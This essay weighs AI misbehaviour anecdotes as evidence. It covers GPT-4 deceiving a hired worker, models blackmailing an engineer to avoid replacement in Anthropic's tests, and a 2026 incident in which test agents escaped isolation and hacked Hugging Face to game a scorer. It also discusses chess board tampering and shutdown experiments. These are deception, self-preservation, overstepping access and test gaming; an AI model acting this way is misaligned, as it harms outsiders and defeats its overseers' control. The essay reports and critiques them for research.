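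Later accounts drew larger conclusions. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) presents the test as demonstrating the generality and agency that a human-level AI would need. It emphasises that GPT-4 devised its excuse autonomously, which is accurate, but the model did not devise the rest of the plan that way. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes another writer who found it perhaps "most frightening" that the model could hire a human and lie about it. The blogger wondered how a system defeated by CAPTCHAs could cope with online payments. METR's transcript shows that the researcher did the clicking and the prompt provided the card.

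In this story, GPT-4 deceived an outsider while pursuing a goal the researchers had assigned. That is a reason for concern, but a separate one from specification gaming. The researchers asked GPT-4 to hire someone and it did, so no score or proxy differed from what they wanted.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's story began with the 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, in a passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models, including some from other companies.

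Anthropic was open about how artificial the tests were. Its summary of *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the company deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, that models preferred ethical options when they had them, and that the company knew of no such behaviour in real use. The research supports a narrower conclusion, which Anthropic also draws, that current safety training doesn't reliably prevent a model from choosing harm when the alternative is failure.

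Retellings differ in how much of this they keep. Lawfare wrote that essentially every model tested "was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage, and even murder" to avoid replacement or shutdown. The article mentions that the companies were simulated, but this sentence omits that the models' alternatives were closed off, so it sounds like a description of their general character. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* has an equally lurid headline but reports that, with one exception, the models behaved harmlessly when the researchers removed the threats to them and their goals.

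The blackmail story isn't specification gaming either, since the models weren't exploiting a flaw in a score. If it counted because the designers left their wish for no blackmail unstated, any harmful act in pursuit of any goal would count too, and the term would be much less useful. Anthropic compares the behaviour to an insider threat, a trusted employee who turns against the company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

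The events of July 2026 are closer to the boat example. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and to OpenAI. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of what the agents did and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

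Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved before. This fits the measurements on impossible tasks, where models cheated much less if they had a way to skip the task or flag it as faulty. OpenAI itself lists the lack of a safe exit among the causes.

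The agents soon had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read about the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but it also reports that most agents already had the right answer and that many continued because they expected this check.

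OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores. This makes the incident an odd example of specification gaming. Cheating to get the answers fits the definition, because it met the literal objective without the hacking skill that the test was supposed to measure. But the intrusion was a further attempt to game a rule that existed only in the agents' reasoning, whereas the boat learned from points it actually received.

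People had created some of the conditions for the agents' attack on Hugging Face, although nobody told the agents to carry it out. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. It also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that allowed agents to cooperate. OpenAI staff had seen some of the message-board activity in late May but had not recognised its significance. The incident therefore illustrates a failure of containment and monitoring as well as a gamed test.

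Short retellings can easily leave out the scorer. The headline *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives no hint that the agents were trying to pass an exam. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport objects to another habit, treating the agents' written reasoning as the thoughts of a plotting creature when it is text that a language model generated in response to prompts. The caution is sensible, though the text still helps predict what the agents did next. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about falsifying their records always gave fooling the scorer, never fooling people, as the reason.

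Anyone retelling the story also has to choose a denominator. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack. That is at most 3.5 percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, but about 58 percent of the 1,200 that used the message board. Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90 percent joined. Most agents apparently never found the board, so the 3.5 percent figure isn't evidence of restraint. The 90 percent figure covers only agents that were already in contact with others who were cheating.

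### Are the newer stories better evidence?

| Story | What readers can check | Setting | Size | Outside scrutiny | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Blog post with video | Video game | Not reported | No replication found | Yes |
| Robot hand | Two sentences and an animation | Simulation | Not reported | Unknown | Yes |
| GPT-4 and the worker | Redacted transcript | Real worker; researcher operated the browser | One run | An outside team ran the test | No |
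| Blackmail | Company's research report | Fictional company | 16 models | Published criticism | No |
| Hugging Face | Company report and separate investigation | Real systems, during a test | One incident, about 1,200 agents | Three investigators on site for six days | Partly |

All three newer stories are better documented than the boat or the hand. The Hugging Face incident is also far more realistic, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. It cannot be dismissed as a quirk of a simulator, and unlike the blackmail test, it did not follow a scenario written to provoke the behavior.

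Its size is easier to overrate. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and influenced each other's behaviour, so they are nothing like 700 separate observations. By the formula for partly dependent cases, even a correlation of 0.1 between agents would reduce 700 to

700 ÷ (1 + 699 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent ones, and the true correlation was probably much higher. For most purposes this is one case, though an exceptionally detailed one.

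Outside scrutiny had limits too. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and received over a thousand complete transcripts, but they concentrated on a single week and didn't cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't confirm its claims. One commenter on a copy of the investigation on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter contrasted this with the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which doesn't need an airline's permission. Even so, Wijk and colleagues had far more access than anyone outside OpenAI had in the boat example.

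### The dispute over anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* appeared a year before the Hugging Face incident. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible and worth studying. But they argue that research on it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms.

The warning comes from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as a sign of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace at first believed that apes could learn language. He then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest string of signs was 16 signs long,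 and it was a repeated request for an orange.

A paper criticizing careless retelling uses the CAPTCHA story as its main example of an anecdote that grew as people repeated it. The paper points out that the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which METR's account confirms. It also says that the transcript isn't publicly available, but METR has published one, with redactions.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise how some studies count hacks. In the chess experiments by Bondarenko and colleagues, models playing a strong chess program sometimes altered the record of the board instead of trying to win by legal moves. This is real specification gaming and probably the closest thing to a boat story for language models. Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But the experimenters' definition of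 a hack also included unexpected moves, which might have been bad chess.

They also argue that some shutdown experiments alarm people only because of the cover story. These experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, one of which is to switch off. Nobody would worry if a model told to recommend one dessert wavered after reading that another was better. The argument works well for these shutdown experiments but less well for blackmail, where the harmful act is what is being tested and can't be replaced with a harmless one.

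Researchers in the field have replied and conceded a good deal. One, who had worked on four of the papers under criticism, welcomed the paper and agreed that claims about how likely a behaviour is need controls and repeatable measurements. But the researcher said that a single demonstration can sometimes show that a model is capable of something, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. The researcher also said that controls matter less in a stress test, which looks for any failure at all, because one failure refutes the claim that a model always behaves as its developer specifies.

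This reply is convincing about what Anthropic's blackmail test was for. It also helps in judging the retellings, since Lawfare's sentence reads as a claim about what models tend to do, which the test was not designed to measure. The researcher also objected to the charge that Anthropic had "admitted" in supplementary materials that the scenario pushed the models towards blackmail. The objection is fair, because this is stated openly in Anthropic's summary. As for the CAPTCHA story, the researcher guessed that the people who wrote it had never expected it to spread as it did, and thought it unfair to blame researchers for every misreading by journalists.

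The sharpest disagreement is over words such as "pretend", "know" and "willing". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't reveal what the actor wants. The researcher drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, it is right to describe the character that way, and that users interact with the character. Another commenter added that strategic deception can't be defined without beliefs, because it means getting someone to believe what you don't. Summerfield and colleagues use much the same definition, so the remaining question is what evidence would show that a model has an accurate belief and hides it. The commenter conceded that experiments to show this are quite hard to design.

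Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the reply that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One wrong call isn't enough to tell whether the player cheated or made a mistake, however high the stakes of the match. They concede that their analogy between apes and AI systems fails in one respect. Apes weren't getting better at language every few months, but AI systems improve so fast that a careful study may arrive too late to be useful.

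### A new short list

Nobody seems to have counted how often writers use the newer stories, so we don't know whether a few of them dominate, but there are reasons to expect that they do, as with the older ones. Summerfield and colleagues already describe the CAPTCHA anecdote as one of the most cited pieces of evidence for scheming. Like the boat story, it fits in a sentence and ends with a good punchline. The blackmail test involves an affair and a threat. Willison called it one of the system card's most entertaining details and wasn't surprised that the press liked it.

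The stories also come from few organizations. The boat, the hand, GPT-4 and the Hugging Face agents were all OpenAI systems. The blackmail test came from Anthropic, where both people who wrote the boat post now work. METR's researchers ran the GPT-4 test, and two of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident came from METR. Five stories from two companies are less varied evidence about AI in general than stories from five companies would be, though this doesn't cast doubt on the events themselves.

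In 2026 The Guardian reported on a study, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, that had identified nearly 700 real-world cases in which AI systems disregarded instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people. These cases offer far more variety than the few older examples. Reports rose fivefold between October and March, but this does not show that AI systems were misbehaving at a higher rate, since reports would also rise fivefold if five times as many people were using AI agents and the rate had stayed the same.

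The Hugging Face incident is the newer story most likely to become a standard example of reward hacking. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and so does one of the outside investigators in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, recreate similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. With that access, they could find out how often the behaviour recurs and which conditions produce it, which nobody did for the boat.
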